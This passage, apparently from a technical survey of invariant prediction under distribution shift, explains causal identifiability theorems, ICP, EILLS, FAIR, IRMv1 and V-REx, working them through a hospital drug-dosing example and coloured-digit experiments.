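Some recent theorems require surprisingly few environments, but they apply to a different kind of shift. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves that a base environment and two others can identify the complete causal graph, regardless of how many variables it has or how nonlinear their relationships are. An earlier version, *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025), required normally distributed noise.

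The proof compares the gradient of the data's log-density across environments. Subtracting the gradients for two environments removes a term that depends only on the causal equations. Two auxiliary environments give two such differences. For a variable that affects no other variable, the ratio of these differences depends only on that variable's own noise and is independent of all the other variables. A method can therefore find such a variable, remove it and repeat the search on the rest.

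The theorem assumes no cycles in the graph, no hidden common causes, no selection bias, and noise that can be worked out exactly from the observed variables. It also assumes that every statistical independence reflects the structure of the graph. The equations must be the same in all three environments, and the noise in every variable must change across them.

The last two requirements rule out the drug example. The prescribing policy is one of the equations, and it differs between hospitals. The noise in severity would also have to change, but Peters and colleagues require it to stay the same. The theorem suits hospitals that share a policy but differ in how much exposure, severity and dosing vary for other reasons.

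Montagna and Locatello tested their method on simulated graphs with 3,000 observations in each of three environments. The estimated ordering contradicted about 10% of the causal links with three variables and 30% with 20. Standard methods for data from a single source did no better than a random ordering. Montagna and Locatello present their algorithm mainly as a check on the theory and do not recommend it for practical use.

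### How many randomly drawn environments are enough

A model can work in new environments without identifying any mechanism. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, consider training environments drawn at random from a population. The goal is a classifier whose error is at most τ, say 30%, in nearly all the other environments. They assume that some classifier in the model class has an error of at most τ − α in every environment, for some margin α, and make no assumptions about causes.

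The number of environments needed depends on the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest collection of environments that the model class can split in every possible way. A split means that, for a given division of the collection into two groups, the class contains a classifier whose error is below τ − α in every environment in the first group and above τ in every environment in the second.

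For example, suppose cows stand on grass and camels on sand in one country, and the backgrounds are reversed in another. A classifier based on shape works in both countries, one that labels any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel works only in the first, one with the opposite background rule works only in the second, and one that reverses the shape rule fails in both. If the model class contains all four classifiers, these two countries form such a collection, so the dimension is at least two.

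Dwork and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the number of environments required, and these bounds match up to logarithmic factors. They also show that the dimension is at most of order D·log(1/α), where D is the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model class's flexibility. Any class that can be learned from ordinary samples can therefore also be learned from a finite number of environments. That number can be small if the environments resemble one another. Their method picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over the training environments.

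This guarantee applies to hospitals from the same population as the training hospitals, and it allows failure in a small fraction of them. If hospitals that withhold the drug are rare, they may all fall within that fraction.

### Estimating diversity from data

Zhou and colleagues suggest a simple way to estimate the diversity of the training environments. For each feature, they compute its correlation with the target in every environment and subtract the smallest correlation from the largest. The diversity estimate is the median of these ranges over all features. For images, the features come from the last hidden layer of a network trained on the pooled data.

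In the drug example, exposure has a correlation of 0.71 with severity in both training hospitals, so the range of its correlation is zero. The dose has a correlation of 0.82 with severity in the first hospital and 0.94 in the second, a range of only 0.13. If the training set included a hospital where a = −1, the range for the dose would be 1.76.

Zhou and colleagues measured diversity on three image datasets. Coloured MNIST consists of digits whose colour correlates with the label. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature. In Waterbirds, it was to recognise the type of bird, with the background as the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group of examples, such as one type of bird on one background.

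| Dataset | Setting | Estimated diversity | Worst-group accuracy, pooled | Worst-group accuracy, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Low: no difference in colour correlation | 0.12 | 54% | 61% |
| Coloured digits | High: colour-flip rates 0.8 apart | 0.45 | 76% | 84% |
| CelebA | Low: spurious bias 0.9 | 0.18 | 76% | 82% |
| CelebA | High: spurious bias 0 | 0.38 | 89% | 90% |
| Waterbirds | Low: spurious bias 0.9 | 0.22 | 68% | 74% |
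| Waterbirds | High: spurious bias 0 | 0.42 | 84% | 86% |

Accuracy rises with estimated diversity for both methods, but only the coloured-digits experiment varies diversity as the theory defines it. For CelebA and Waterbirds, the "high-diversity" setting removes the shared spurious correlation, so pooled training would improve even if the environments did not differ. In that setting, IRM's advantage over pooled training shrinks from 6 points to 1 on CelebA and from 6 to 2 on Waterbirds. On the coloured digits, it is 7 points with identical environments and 8 with very different ones. IRM cannot identify the invariant features from identical environments, so the 7-point advantage must come from something else.

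The low-diversity digits also show that the estimated range stays above zero even when the true range should be zero. The measured 0.12 is presumably sampling noise, since taking the largest and smallest of several noisy correlations exaggerates the range, especially in small samples.

The estimate can also miss real problems. In the two-drug example, both doses vary widely, but the difference between them is constant. Because the estimate is a median, it can be close to zero when most features are stable, even if the correlation of one important feature reverses. A low value may also mean that there are no spurious features.

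A causal feature can also have a wide range. If the standard deviation of exposure were 2 at the second hospital instead of 1, its correlation with severity would rise from 0.71 to 0.89, although its effect would be unchanged. Its range of 0.19 would then exceed the dose's range of 0.16. Patel's second condition requires this kind of shift, so discarding features with wide ranges could remove the true cause. Comparing regression slopes avoids the mistake in this case, because the slope for exposure is 1 in both hospitals.

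When the estimate is low, Zhou and colleagues recommend first collecting more diverse environments, because in their theory the critical sample size grows as diversity falls. They give no cutoff for what counts as low.

### Diversity also improves pooled training

The robustness gain depends on the error of pooled training, which more diverse training environments can also reduce. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) proposes this as a reason why pooled training sometimes matches or beats methods designed for new environments. The paper compares two pairs of training environments on coloured digits. The colour disagreed with the label in 10% and 50% of cases in one pair, and in 10% and 20% in the other. The paper reports that performance in a test environment with 90% disagreement rose with the size of the shift between training environments.

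That comparison changes both the size of the shift and how well the colour predicts on average. The average rate of disagreement is 30% in the first pair, which has the larger shift, and 15% in the second. Zheng and Teng's regression example has the same problem. There, a spurious feature equals the target plus noise with variance c, and the target's cause leaves variance b unexplained. Least squares gives the spurious feature a weight of b/(b + c), where c is the average over the environments when the data are pooled. With b = 1, going from three environments with c between 1 and 3 to thirty with c between 1 and 30 lowers the weight from 0.33 to 0.06. A single environment with c = 15.5 would also give 0.06, without any shift.

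The paper's general theorems assume an upper limit on how much the training environments differ, and the error bound improves as this limit rises. But identical environments also satisfy the assumption and get the same bound, so the theorems cannot show that larger differences between environments help.

The drug example can separate the two effects. Suppose the model will be used in a hospital with a = −2, where predicting from exposure alone gives an error of 1. Suppose also that a third hospital joins the original two in equal proportion.

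| Training hospitals | Does X2 − X1 pass IRM's test? | Pooled error at a = −2 | Possible robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, 2 | Yes | 5.36 | 4.36 |
| a = 1, 2, 3 | No | 4.36 | 3.36 |
| a = 1, 2, −1 | No | 1.84 | 0.84 |

Adding either hospital lets IRM identify exposure as the invariant feature. Adding the one with a = 3 preserves most of the possible robustness gain, because the dose still rises with severity at every training hospital. Adding the one with a = −1 removes most of that gain, because its policy offsets those of the other two hospitals.

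## Finding invariant predictors among measured variables

When the inputs are columns in a table, such as exposure and drug dose, an analyst can check combinations of columns one at a time. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the subset search of Peters and colleagues, does this with statistical tests and limits the chance of identifying a false cause, but it often identifies no causes. Later methods find more causes but protect less well against false ones. Every known method for the general problem requires a search that can grow exponentially with the number of columns.

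### Invariant causal prediction step by step

ICP needs a table with a target, some candidate inputs and a label that gives each row's environment. The analyst chooses a false-alarm rate α, say 5%, and then takes three steps:

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test whether the target's relationship with that subset is the same in every environment.
2. Accept every subset that the test does not reject at level α.
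3. Report the inputs that belong to all the accepted subsets.

Peters and colleagues give two tests for linear models. The first fits a regression to all environments except one, predicts the target in the one left out, and checks whether the errors are larger than expected by chance. This test is exact if the noise is normally distributed. The second is faster but approximate. It fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted values) have the same mean and variance in every environment.

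The probability that ICP reports anything other than a causal parent is at most α. The set of true parents is invariant, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. ICP reports only the variables common to every accepted set, so if the test accepts the set of true parents, every variable ICP reports is a true parent. ICP may run thousands of tests, but the guarantee depends only on the test of the true parent set, so ICP needs no correction for multiple testing.

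The guarantee also holds when the environments are too similar to identify anything. With identical environments, ICP normally accepts the empty subset and reports no causal predictors. The guarantee does require that the environments do not change the target's mechanism and that no hidden confounder links the target to its parents. If either assumption fails, the test may reject every subset, in which case Peters and colleagues make no causal claim.

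The environment label can come from any recorded variable that the target does not affect. Peters and colleagues did this with data on 4,739 American pupils, where the target was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether the nearest four-year college was more or less than 10 miles away. ICP accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 subsets of the 13 recorded attributes, not including the empty one. For each attribute, they combined the confidence intervals from all the accepted subsets. At the 90% level, only the intervals for the pupil's test score (a positive effect) and having a father without a degree (a negative effect) excluded zero. Both are plausible causes, but nobody knows the true causes in this dataset.

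### ICP on the hospital example

The drug example has only four subsets to test. The table gives the residual variance at the two training hospitals after a pooled regression on each subset, assuming unlimited data. All the means are zero, so the faster test only has to compare variances. In the last column, exposure has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1 at the second hospital.

| Inputs | Original hospitals | Exposure more variable at the second hospital |
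|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 2 | 2 and 5 |
| X1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| X2 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.56 and 0.24 | 0.62 and 0.22 |

At the original hospitals, ICP accepts the empty subset and {X1}, whose intersection is empty, so it reports no inputs. The search can stop as soon as ICP accepts the empty subset, because accepting more subsets cannot add inputs to the intersection.

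When exposure varies more at the second hospital, severity does too. The test then rejects the empty subset, leaving only {X1}, so ICP reports X1.

The shift has to be large enough to detect. If the standard deviation of exposure were 1.1 at the second hospital, the variance of severity would rise only from 2 to 2.21. A standard test of equal variances at the 5% level would need about 4,200 patients per hospital to have a 90% chance of detecting this increase.

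An empty answer still allows a prediction, which is the average severity for everyone. This has an error of 2 at the test hospital, compared with 3.12 for pooled training, so the robustness gain is 1.12, about half of what X1 would have achieved.

### Predicting the effects of gene deletions

Peters and colleagues' most informative test used yeast, because they could check the predictions against separate experiments. The dataset gives the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains, each with a different gene deleted. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and merged the deletion strains into a second, because each strain had contributed only one sample. ICP allows this merging because the target's relationship with its parents is the same in every strain and therefore in the mixture.

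The effects of deleting a gene must be predicted without data from the strain missing that gene, so Peters and colleagues divided the strains into three groups and made the predictions for each group from the other two. They also left out any strain missing the target gene. For each target, they preselected ten candidate causes with a standard regression method and tested subsets of up to three. They kept only cases where ICP identified a single cause and at least one subset fitted the data reasonably well.

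A predicted effect counted as correct if deleting the first gene moved the activity of the second into the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of all gene pairs meet this standard. ICP made eight predictions that could be checked against the data, and six were correct. Random guessing would get more than four right less than once in a thousand attempts. Two rival methods that estimate a causal graph each got two of their eight strongest predictions right, as did a ranking by correlation in the pooled data.

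The success rate depended on the settings, but every variant beat chance. A different preselection method gave five correct predictions out of eight. Relaxing the requirement that some subset fit well gave nine out of 21, which suggests that the requirement was screening out cases where the model's assumptions failed. Predictions of indirect effects also counted as correct, so the standard was looser than one limited to the direct causes ICP is designed to find.

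The number of predictions is as informative as their accuracy. ICP predicted an effect for only eight of about nine million pairs of a deleted gene and a target, although roughly 800,000 of those pairs meet the standard for an effect.

### Why ICP finds so few causes

ICP reports an input only if the test rejects every subset that leaves it out, so accepting even one such subset excludes the input. This happens often with small samples. Strong correlations make the problem worse, because a non-causal input that closely tracks a cause can take its place in an accepted subset.

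Larger samples do not always help ICP. In Fan and colleagues' simulation of two environments with 12 inputs, three of them causal parents, ICP failed to select the parents even with 1,000 observations per environment. In Peters and colleagues' own simulations, which covered 100 settings, ICP had the highest rate of exact recovery in 23 settings, while a method that exploits non-normal distributions had the highest rate in 54. But ICP's rate of false selections stayed at or below its guaranteed limit of 5%, while every other method's rate reached 40% or more in some settings.

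One response is to ask for a weaker guarantee. Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, assign each input the largest p-value from the invariance tests of subsets that exclude it. A small p-value is strong evidence against invariance. Reporting the inputs whose assigned value is at most α gives the same answer as ICP.

They use the same tests to derive two other kinds of result. One controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false causes among the reported inputs. The other gives a lower bound on the number of true causes in any group of inputs, even one the analyst chooses after seeing the data. These bounds need no extra assumptions and keep everything that ICP would have reported.

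Li and Goeman illustrate this with a simulated dataset that they call relatively extreme, in which eight of the ten inputs are causes and α is 0.2. ICP finds only one of the eight causes. Controlling the false discovery rate allows a set of seven inputs, five of which are true causes. The lower bound shows, with 80% confidence, that one group of four inputs contains at least three causes, and it in fact contains exactly three. An analyst who wants a shortlist for further experiments would learn much more from these last two results than from the one cause ICP finds.

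These weaker guarantees do not help with the original two hospitals. As long as the test accepts the empty subset, the data are compatible with severity having no causes among the inputs, so the lower bound is zero for every group.

### Tests that reject the true causes

ICP's guarantee requires a test that rejects the true parents no more often than its nominal rate. This is hard to achieve without assuming linear relationships. Patel compared several tests that allow for curved relationships, using simulated systems with ten inputs, five environments and a sample size of 2,000. Patel ran each test on the true set of parents, so every rejection was a false alarm, and the nominal false-alarm rate was 5%.

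| Test | False-alarm rate, linear system | False-alarm rates, two nonlinear systems | Detects an added effect of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares rows with similar predicted values | 0.493 | 0.500 and 0.240 | 81% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 1.000 and 0.973 | 100% |
| Flexible model, no grouping of rows | 0.060 | 0.020 and 0.160 | 86% |
| Flexible model, compares rows with similar inputs | 0.067 | 0.060 and 0.087 | 28% |

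Shifts in the inputs cause the trouble. If patients at one hospital have much higher exposure, a test has to compare severity at equal exposure. The test in the first row groups patients by predicted severity alone. Two patients with the same prediction can have quite different inputs, and the test counts the resulting differences as a change in mechanism. The generalised covariance measure has to estimate how likely each data row is to come from each environment, given its inputs. When the shifts are strong, the environment is almost certain for most rows, and the calculation fails.

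With a false-alarm rate of 0.493, the test accepts the true parents only about half the time, so ICP's 95% guarantee falls to about 51%. In a separate simulation with 1,000 inputs and a sample size of 1,000, Patel found that the intersection of the accepted subsets contained an average of 0.38 false causes, because the test sometimes rejected the true parents.

Patel adopted the test in the last row. It comes close to the nominal rate but detects an added effect of the target in only 28% of cases. This low detection rate does little harm to ICP, because accepting a set that contains all the parents and one extra input cannot remove a parent from the intersection. It would be a serious problem for someone who picks the accepted subset with the lowest prediction error, because that subset would often include the spurious input.

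None of this shows that the original linear tests are badly calibrated. In Patel's large simulation, linear ICP with a sample size of 2,000 found half of the true parents and made no false selections, though there were only eight runs.

### Combining invariance with prediction error

Fan and colleagues avoid both the tests and the intersection. Their method, environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), chooses the coefficients b that minimise

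average squared error + γ · Σ average over environments of (E[r·Xj])²

where r is the residual and the sum runs over the inputs j with a nonzero coefficient. The analyst sets γ, the strength of the invariance penalty.

The penalty measures whether the residual correlates with the selected inputs. Ordinary least squares removes that correlation within a single environment, so the penalty is zero only if the same coefficients are the least-squares solution for the selected inputs in every environment. The penalty ignores the unselected inputs because including them could penalize the causal predictor. In the drug example, the residual from that predictor is u, which correlates with the dose.

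The squared-error term favours informative inputs, which the penalty alone would not do, since a model with no inputs has a penalty of zero.

For the original two hospitals, the lowest value of the objective for each choice of inputs is:

| Selected inputs | γ = 0 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.50 | 2.51 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.40 | 1.74 |

With γ = 0, EILLS is pooled training and uses both inputs. Once γ exceeds about 4.3, it uses only X1. Because EILLS can choose between invariant sets by their error, it finds the cause at the same two hospitals where ICP finds none.

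With unlimited data, as Gu and colleagues explain, EILLS finds all the parents but may add other inputs, whereas ICP reports all the parents or only some of them. Suppose staff also prescribe a second drug in response to severity, and follow the same policy for it at both training hospitals. EILLS would keep the second drug's dose as a predictor, because nothing in the data shows that its relationship with severity can change. The model would do badly at a hospital with a different policy for that drug. EILLS also lacks ICP's protection when the environments are too similar, because its theory assumes they are diverse enough to expose every spurious variable.

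In the simulation with 12 inputs, EILLS gave good estimates with as few as 100 observations per environment. Fan and colleagues fixed γ at 20 for EILLS but used the true coefficients to choose the best penalty strengths for anchor regression and IRM. Even so, anchor regression stayed close to the pooled solution, and IRM moved only slightly away from it. They designed this simulation to illustrate EILLS, and its environments satisfy the method's assumptions.

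A very large γ makes EILLS somewhat more conservative, like ICP. In one simulated dataset with 300 observations per environment, EILLS selected all three parents and no spurious input for any γ between 15 and 3,000. It also selected one unrelated input, which does little harm. Above about 4,000, it kept only one parent. In a finite sample, the correlations in the penalty are never exactly zero, so each extra input adds a little to the penalty. When γ is large enough, the increase outweighs the gain in accuracy from including the input.

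### Extending the idea to neural networks

EILLS checks only for linear correlation. If the residual were X1² − 1, it could be uncorrelated with X1 even though X1 determines it exactly. Fan and colleagues suggest adding chosen functions of each input to the penalty, such as its square. In *Causality pursuit from heterogeneous environments via neural adversarial invariance learning*, Gu, Fang, Bühlmann and Fan (2024) use neural networks to look for such functions automatically. Their method is called focused adversarial invariance regularisation (FAIR).

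FAIR trains a network g to predict the target from the selected inputs. For each environment, it also trains a second network f, which sees the same inputs and tries to predict the residual r = Y − g. The second network maximises the average of

r·f − f²/2

The best possible f is the expected residual given the selected inputs, and the average then equals half the mean square of that expected residual. This average is zero only if the selected inputs carry no information about the average residual. FAIR multiplies this quantity by γ, adds it to the prediction error, and trains g to minimise the total. The method is called adversarial because the two sets of networks are trained toward opposing goals. If g gives the correct average of the target in every environment, the expected residual is zero, and so is the added term.

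FAIR still needs a way to select inputs. Trying every subset would mean training networks for each one, so the method gives each input a switch. During training, the switches take random values between 0 and 1 and gradually settle near one end or the other. This technique, the Gumbel trick, makes the selection smooth enough for gradient descent, the usual way of training a network. Gu and colleagues note as a weakness that the theory covers only the best possible solution to the training problem, and nothing guarantees that gradient descent will find it.

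### Why the search is slow

Each additional column doubles the number of subsets. Ten columns give 1,024, twenty give about a million and thirty give about a billion.

Adding variables one at a time is faster but can miss the invariant set. Suppose the target is A + B + noise, and the distributions of A and B both change between environments. Neither A nor B is invariant alone, but the two together are. A search that moves only from one invariant set to another would never reach the pair.

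Gu and colleagues prove that this difficulty is inherent to the problem. They consider two environments and assume that the analyst knows all the variances and covariances exactly, as if from unlimited data. They show that it is still NP-hard to decide whether any group of inputs has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. One that always decided this question in polynomial time would also yield polynomial-time algorithms for a huge class of other problems for which none are known. Under the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem exists.

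The proof starts from 3SAT, a logic puzzle that lists conditions on true-or-false statements and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Each condition involves three statements and is met when at least one of them has the required value. Gu and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle into a pair of covariance matrices so that each solution corresponds to one invariant group of inputs. Anyone who could find invariant groups quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

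The result still holds when the environments determine the answer uniquely, so identifiability does not make the search easy. It also holds when each input correlates with only a few others and when every wrong answer is clearly not invariant.

Ordinary variable selection is hard too, but analysts can often get good predictions without finding exactly the right variables. The lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, runs quickly and predicts well under fairly mild conditions. But Gu and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method for finding invariant predictors can guarantee even a reasonable prediction error. This is a worst-case result, and a particular hospital dataset may be much easier.

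Zhou and colleagues study random samples instead of specially constructed matrices. They show that for some problems, an exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate number of samples, but no fast algorithm can succeed with the same data. This result assumes that a certain kind of sparse regression problem, in which a few hidden inputs determine the target, is hard for every fast algorithm. Zhou and colleagues take such a problem and add one spurious feature whose relationship with the target differs between environments. Finding the invariant features then also solves the original problem.

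In this construction, the spurious feature is easy to detect from its changing covariance with the target. Finding the hidden inputs is hard, and would be just as hard without the spurious feature. The theorem therefore shows that invariant learning can be as hard as the hardest sparse regression, but it does not show that removing spurious features adds to the difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues compared search methods in simulations that by default had 20 inputs, four of them invariant, and four environments. Many of the spurious inputs looked nearly invariant. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. With the data held fixed, accuracy rose steadily with the amount of computation, from testing inputs separately, to adding them one at a time, to tracking several candidate sets at once, to trying every set.

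These simulated problems do not implement the construction in the proof, and 27 is the largest gap observed. But there are only 4,845 ways to choose four inputs out of 20, and an ordinary computer can check them all if each one requires only a linear regression. For a table of that size, a fast method could use far more data than necessary and save very little time.

### Making the search manageable

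The simplest shortcut for larger tables is to limit the size of the subsets. With 100 inputs, there are 166,751 subsets of up to three inputs, which is a feasible number of linear regressions. With that limit, the analyst has to be confident that the target has no more than three causal parents among the inputs.

Screening reduces the number of inputs before the search begins. An ordinary regression on the pooled data picks a shortlist of good predictors, and the invariance method searches only within it. The shortlist usually includes spurious inputs too, which the second stage is meant to remove. Peters and colleagues show that if the shortlist contains all the parents with probability at least 1 − α, ICP makes a false selection with probability at most 2α. The second stage cannot recover a parent missing from the shortlist. In Patel's simulation with 1,000 inputs and a sample size of 2,000,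 the shortlist of ten contained 84% of the parents on average.

The estimator of Gu and colleagues moves gradually from the pooled to the invariant solution. The analyst can control the amount of computation by limiting the size of the groups of inputs that the method compares across environments. With 100 inputs, there are 5,050 groups of one or two inputs and 166,750 groups of up to three. After these comparisons, the remaining optimisation is similar to the lasso and runs quickly. With no limit on group size, the method needs only the same assumptions as EILLS to find the causal solution.

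Gradient descent with switches, as in FAIR, also works for EILLS. Fan and colleagues tried it on simulated data with 70 inputs, far too many for an exhaustive search.

| Approach | Number of inputs | Search | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICP on the pupils | 13 | All 8,192 subsets | Time doubles with each extra input |
| ICP on yeast | 6,170 | Subsets of up to three from a shortlist of ten | The shortlist may omit a cause |
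| Patel's simulation | 1,000 | Subsets of up to four from a shortlist of ten | The shortlist may omit a cause |
| EILLS with switches | 70 | Gradient descent | The search may miss the best subset |

Another option is mixed-integer programming, which Fan and colleagues suggest for future work. It represents the selection of each input as a variable that must be 0 or 1 and leaves the coefficients continuous. A solver can then discard many subsets at once by proving that none of them can beat the best solution found so far. If the solver runs to completion, it proves that its answer is optimal, which gradient descent cannot do. Its running time can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

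Stronger assumptions can make the search unnecessary. Anchor regression, for example, is fast because it assumes that environments only add disturbances to the variables and leave all the causal equations unchanged. A difference in prescribing policy breaks that assumption, so anchor regression would give the wrong answer in the drug example.

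## Training a neural network with an invariance penalty

The subset methods don't suit images and text, because a network must first compute the features that matter, such as an animal's shape or an article's topic, from pixels or words. IRM is designed for such inputs.

### From a two-level problem to one penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues begin with a network Φ that turns each input into features and a final predictor w that turns the features into a prediction. The outer problem is to choose Φ and w to minimize the total error over the training environments. The inner problems restrict this choice by requiring w to have the lowest possible error in each environment separately, given the features. Whenever Φ changes during training, the best w for each environment changes too, so an exact method would have to solve all the inner problems again.

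A penalty can replace the inner problems if it measures how far w is from the best final predictor in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues use the slope of the error, meaning how quickly the error would change if w changed slightly. The slope is zero when w is the best predictor. They don't use the distance between the two sets of weights because it can grow without limit as the network comes closer to ignoring a feature. Suppose the features in the drug example are X1 and c·X2, where the network can adjust c, and w puts a weight of 1 on the first and 0 on the second. At the hospital with a = 1, the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5/c. As c approaches 0, the network comes closer to ignoring the dose, but the best second weight grows without limit (it is 50 when c = 0.01), and so does its distance from w. The slope varies smoothly with c.

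Training can still shrink the squared slope without changing any prediction. For example, dividing the features by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 makes the squared slope a million times smaller. Fixing w prevents this. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that w can be the number 1, so that the network's output f is already the prediction. The inner condition then holds exactly when no rescaling of the predictions would lower the error in any training environment.

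The resulting method, IRMv1, minimises

sum over environments of [ error of f + λ · (slope of the error of w·f at w = 1)² ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For squared error, the slope is

2 · (average of f² − average of f·Y)

Networks usually train on small random batches, and the square of a noisy slope estimate is too large on average. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the slopes estimated from two independent batches, which gives the true squared slope on average.

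### The penalty in the drug example

For the pooled predictor, 0.4·X1 + 0.4·X2, the averages of f² and f·Y are 0.96 and 1.20 at the first training hospital, and 2.24 and 2.00 at the second. The slopes are therefore −0.48 and +0.48. The predictions should be 25% larger at the first hospital and 11% smaller at the second. The two slopes cancel in the pooled data, so pooled training leaves the predictor unchanged, but the squared slopes add up to a penalty of 0.46. For X1, both averages are 1 at both hospitals, so the penalty is zero.

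Setting both slopes to zero gives exactly three linear predictors: X1, the misleading combination 0.5·(X2 − X1), and 0. With a finite λ, the best solution never quite reaches X1:

| λ | Weight on exposure | Weight on dose | Error at a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3.12 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 1.13 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.006 | 1.01 |

Close to X1, a small weight b2 on the dose lowers the total training error by about 6·b2 but adds about 72·b2⁴ to the penalty, once the weight on exposure has adjusted. The best b2 is therefore inversely proportional to the cube root of λ, so making it ten times smaller requires a λ a thousand times larger.

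When λ is large, the training objective also has a local minimum near each of the other two zero-penalty predictors, so the result depends on where training starts. A network whose initial predictions are close to zero could get stuck there if the full penalty were applied from the beginning.

### When to switch the penalty on

The best-known schedule comes from the coloured-digit experiment of Arjovsky and colleagues. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong. The colour does not match the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Pooled training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, while IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained only on grey digits scored 73.0% in the test.

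According to *Fishr* (2021), that result used a λ of about 91,257, with the full penalty starting after 190 training steps. A random search over 50 trials chose these values using the test environment, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, so the 66.9% is an optimistic estimate.

The timing of the jump matters a good deal. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) found that the original code worked on the coloured digits only if λ jumped after roughly 200 to 300 steps. On an extended version of the task, no timing worked well. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals within each batch, made IRM work fairly consistently on the original digits even without a jump.

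A simpler schedule starts with ordinary pooled training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) used 400 pooled steps on the coloured digits, followed by 200 with the penalty. It suggests that this schedule can probably replace the more delicate ones, and that a lower learning rate after the switch makes training more stable. Both suggestions are side observations from other experiments.

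### Penalising differences in error

V-REx, which Krueger and colleagues introduced in 2020, penalises the variance of the error across environments. It is based on the idea, explained in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025), that a weighted average of the environments' errors can represent an environment more extreme than any in the training set if some of the weights are negative. For example, if the errors are 0.56 and 0.24, weights of 2 and −1 give 0.88. A predictor does well on all such combinations only if its errors are nearly equal, and the variance penalty directly reduces the differences between them.

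IRMv1 and V-REx can disagree completely, as the drug example shows:

| Predictor | Errors at the training hospitals | IRMv1 penalty | Variance of the errors | Error at a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4·X1 + 0.4·X2 (pooled) | 0.56 and 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.026 | 3.12 |
| X1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5·(X2 − X1) | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

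V-REx rules out the combination that IRMv1 allows. But with a very strong penalty it would produce 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, which has the same low error at both training hospitals and does worse than pooling in the test. A third training hospital with any other policy would prevent this, because for fixed weights the error is a quadratic function of a and can't take the same value at three different policies unless the dose has no weight.

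V-REx also assumes more than IRM. If severity were harder to predict at one hospital, with a noise variance of 2 instead of 1, the errors of X1 would be 1 and 2. V-REx would then penalise X1, the true cause, whereas the IRMv1 penalty would still be zero.

### Predictors that pass the scalar test without being invariant

Reducing the final predictor to a single number weakens the test, and adding environments does not always make up for this. Kamath and colleagues show this with a simplified version of the coloured digits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit's shape X1 equals Y but is flipped with probability α, and its colour X2 equals Y but is flipped with probability β. Only β varies between environments.

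Scalar IRM works and predicts 0.5·X1 when α = 0.25 and the training values of β are 0.1 and 0.2, as in the original experiment. It fails with α = 0.1 and β values of 0.2 and 0.25. In the table, "full IRM" allows any function as the final predictor, a positive prediction favours the label that the shape indicates, and the loss is half the squared error.

| Method | Prediction when shape and colour agree | Prediction when they disagree | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 (test) |
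|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Scalar IRM relies on colour even more than pooled training does. When shape and colour disagree, the average label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second, so its prediction of 0.29 is too low in both. When they agree, its prediction of 0.96 is slightly too high in both. The two errors cancel in the scalar test because no single rescaling of all the predictions would help. Full IRM compares the average label separately for each predicted value, so it detects the difference between 0.38 and 0.50.

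Adding any number of training environments with β below 0.28 changes nothing. The scalar condition is linear in β, so a predictor that satisfies it at two values satisfies it at all of them. The problem arises whenever α is below about 0.146 or above 0.854. The problem affects confidence more than accuracy here, since all three predictors follow the shape and choose the same label for every input.

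Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits with these flip rates, using 100 random settings for each method. IRMv1 did about as well as pooled training, whereas it had clearly done better on the original task. The theory predicts that IRMv1 will do worse than pooled training, but this happened only when they gave the network the grey image and the colour separately.

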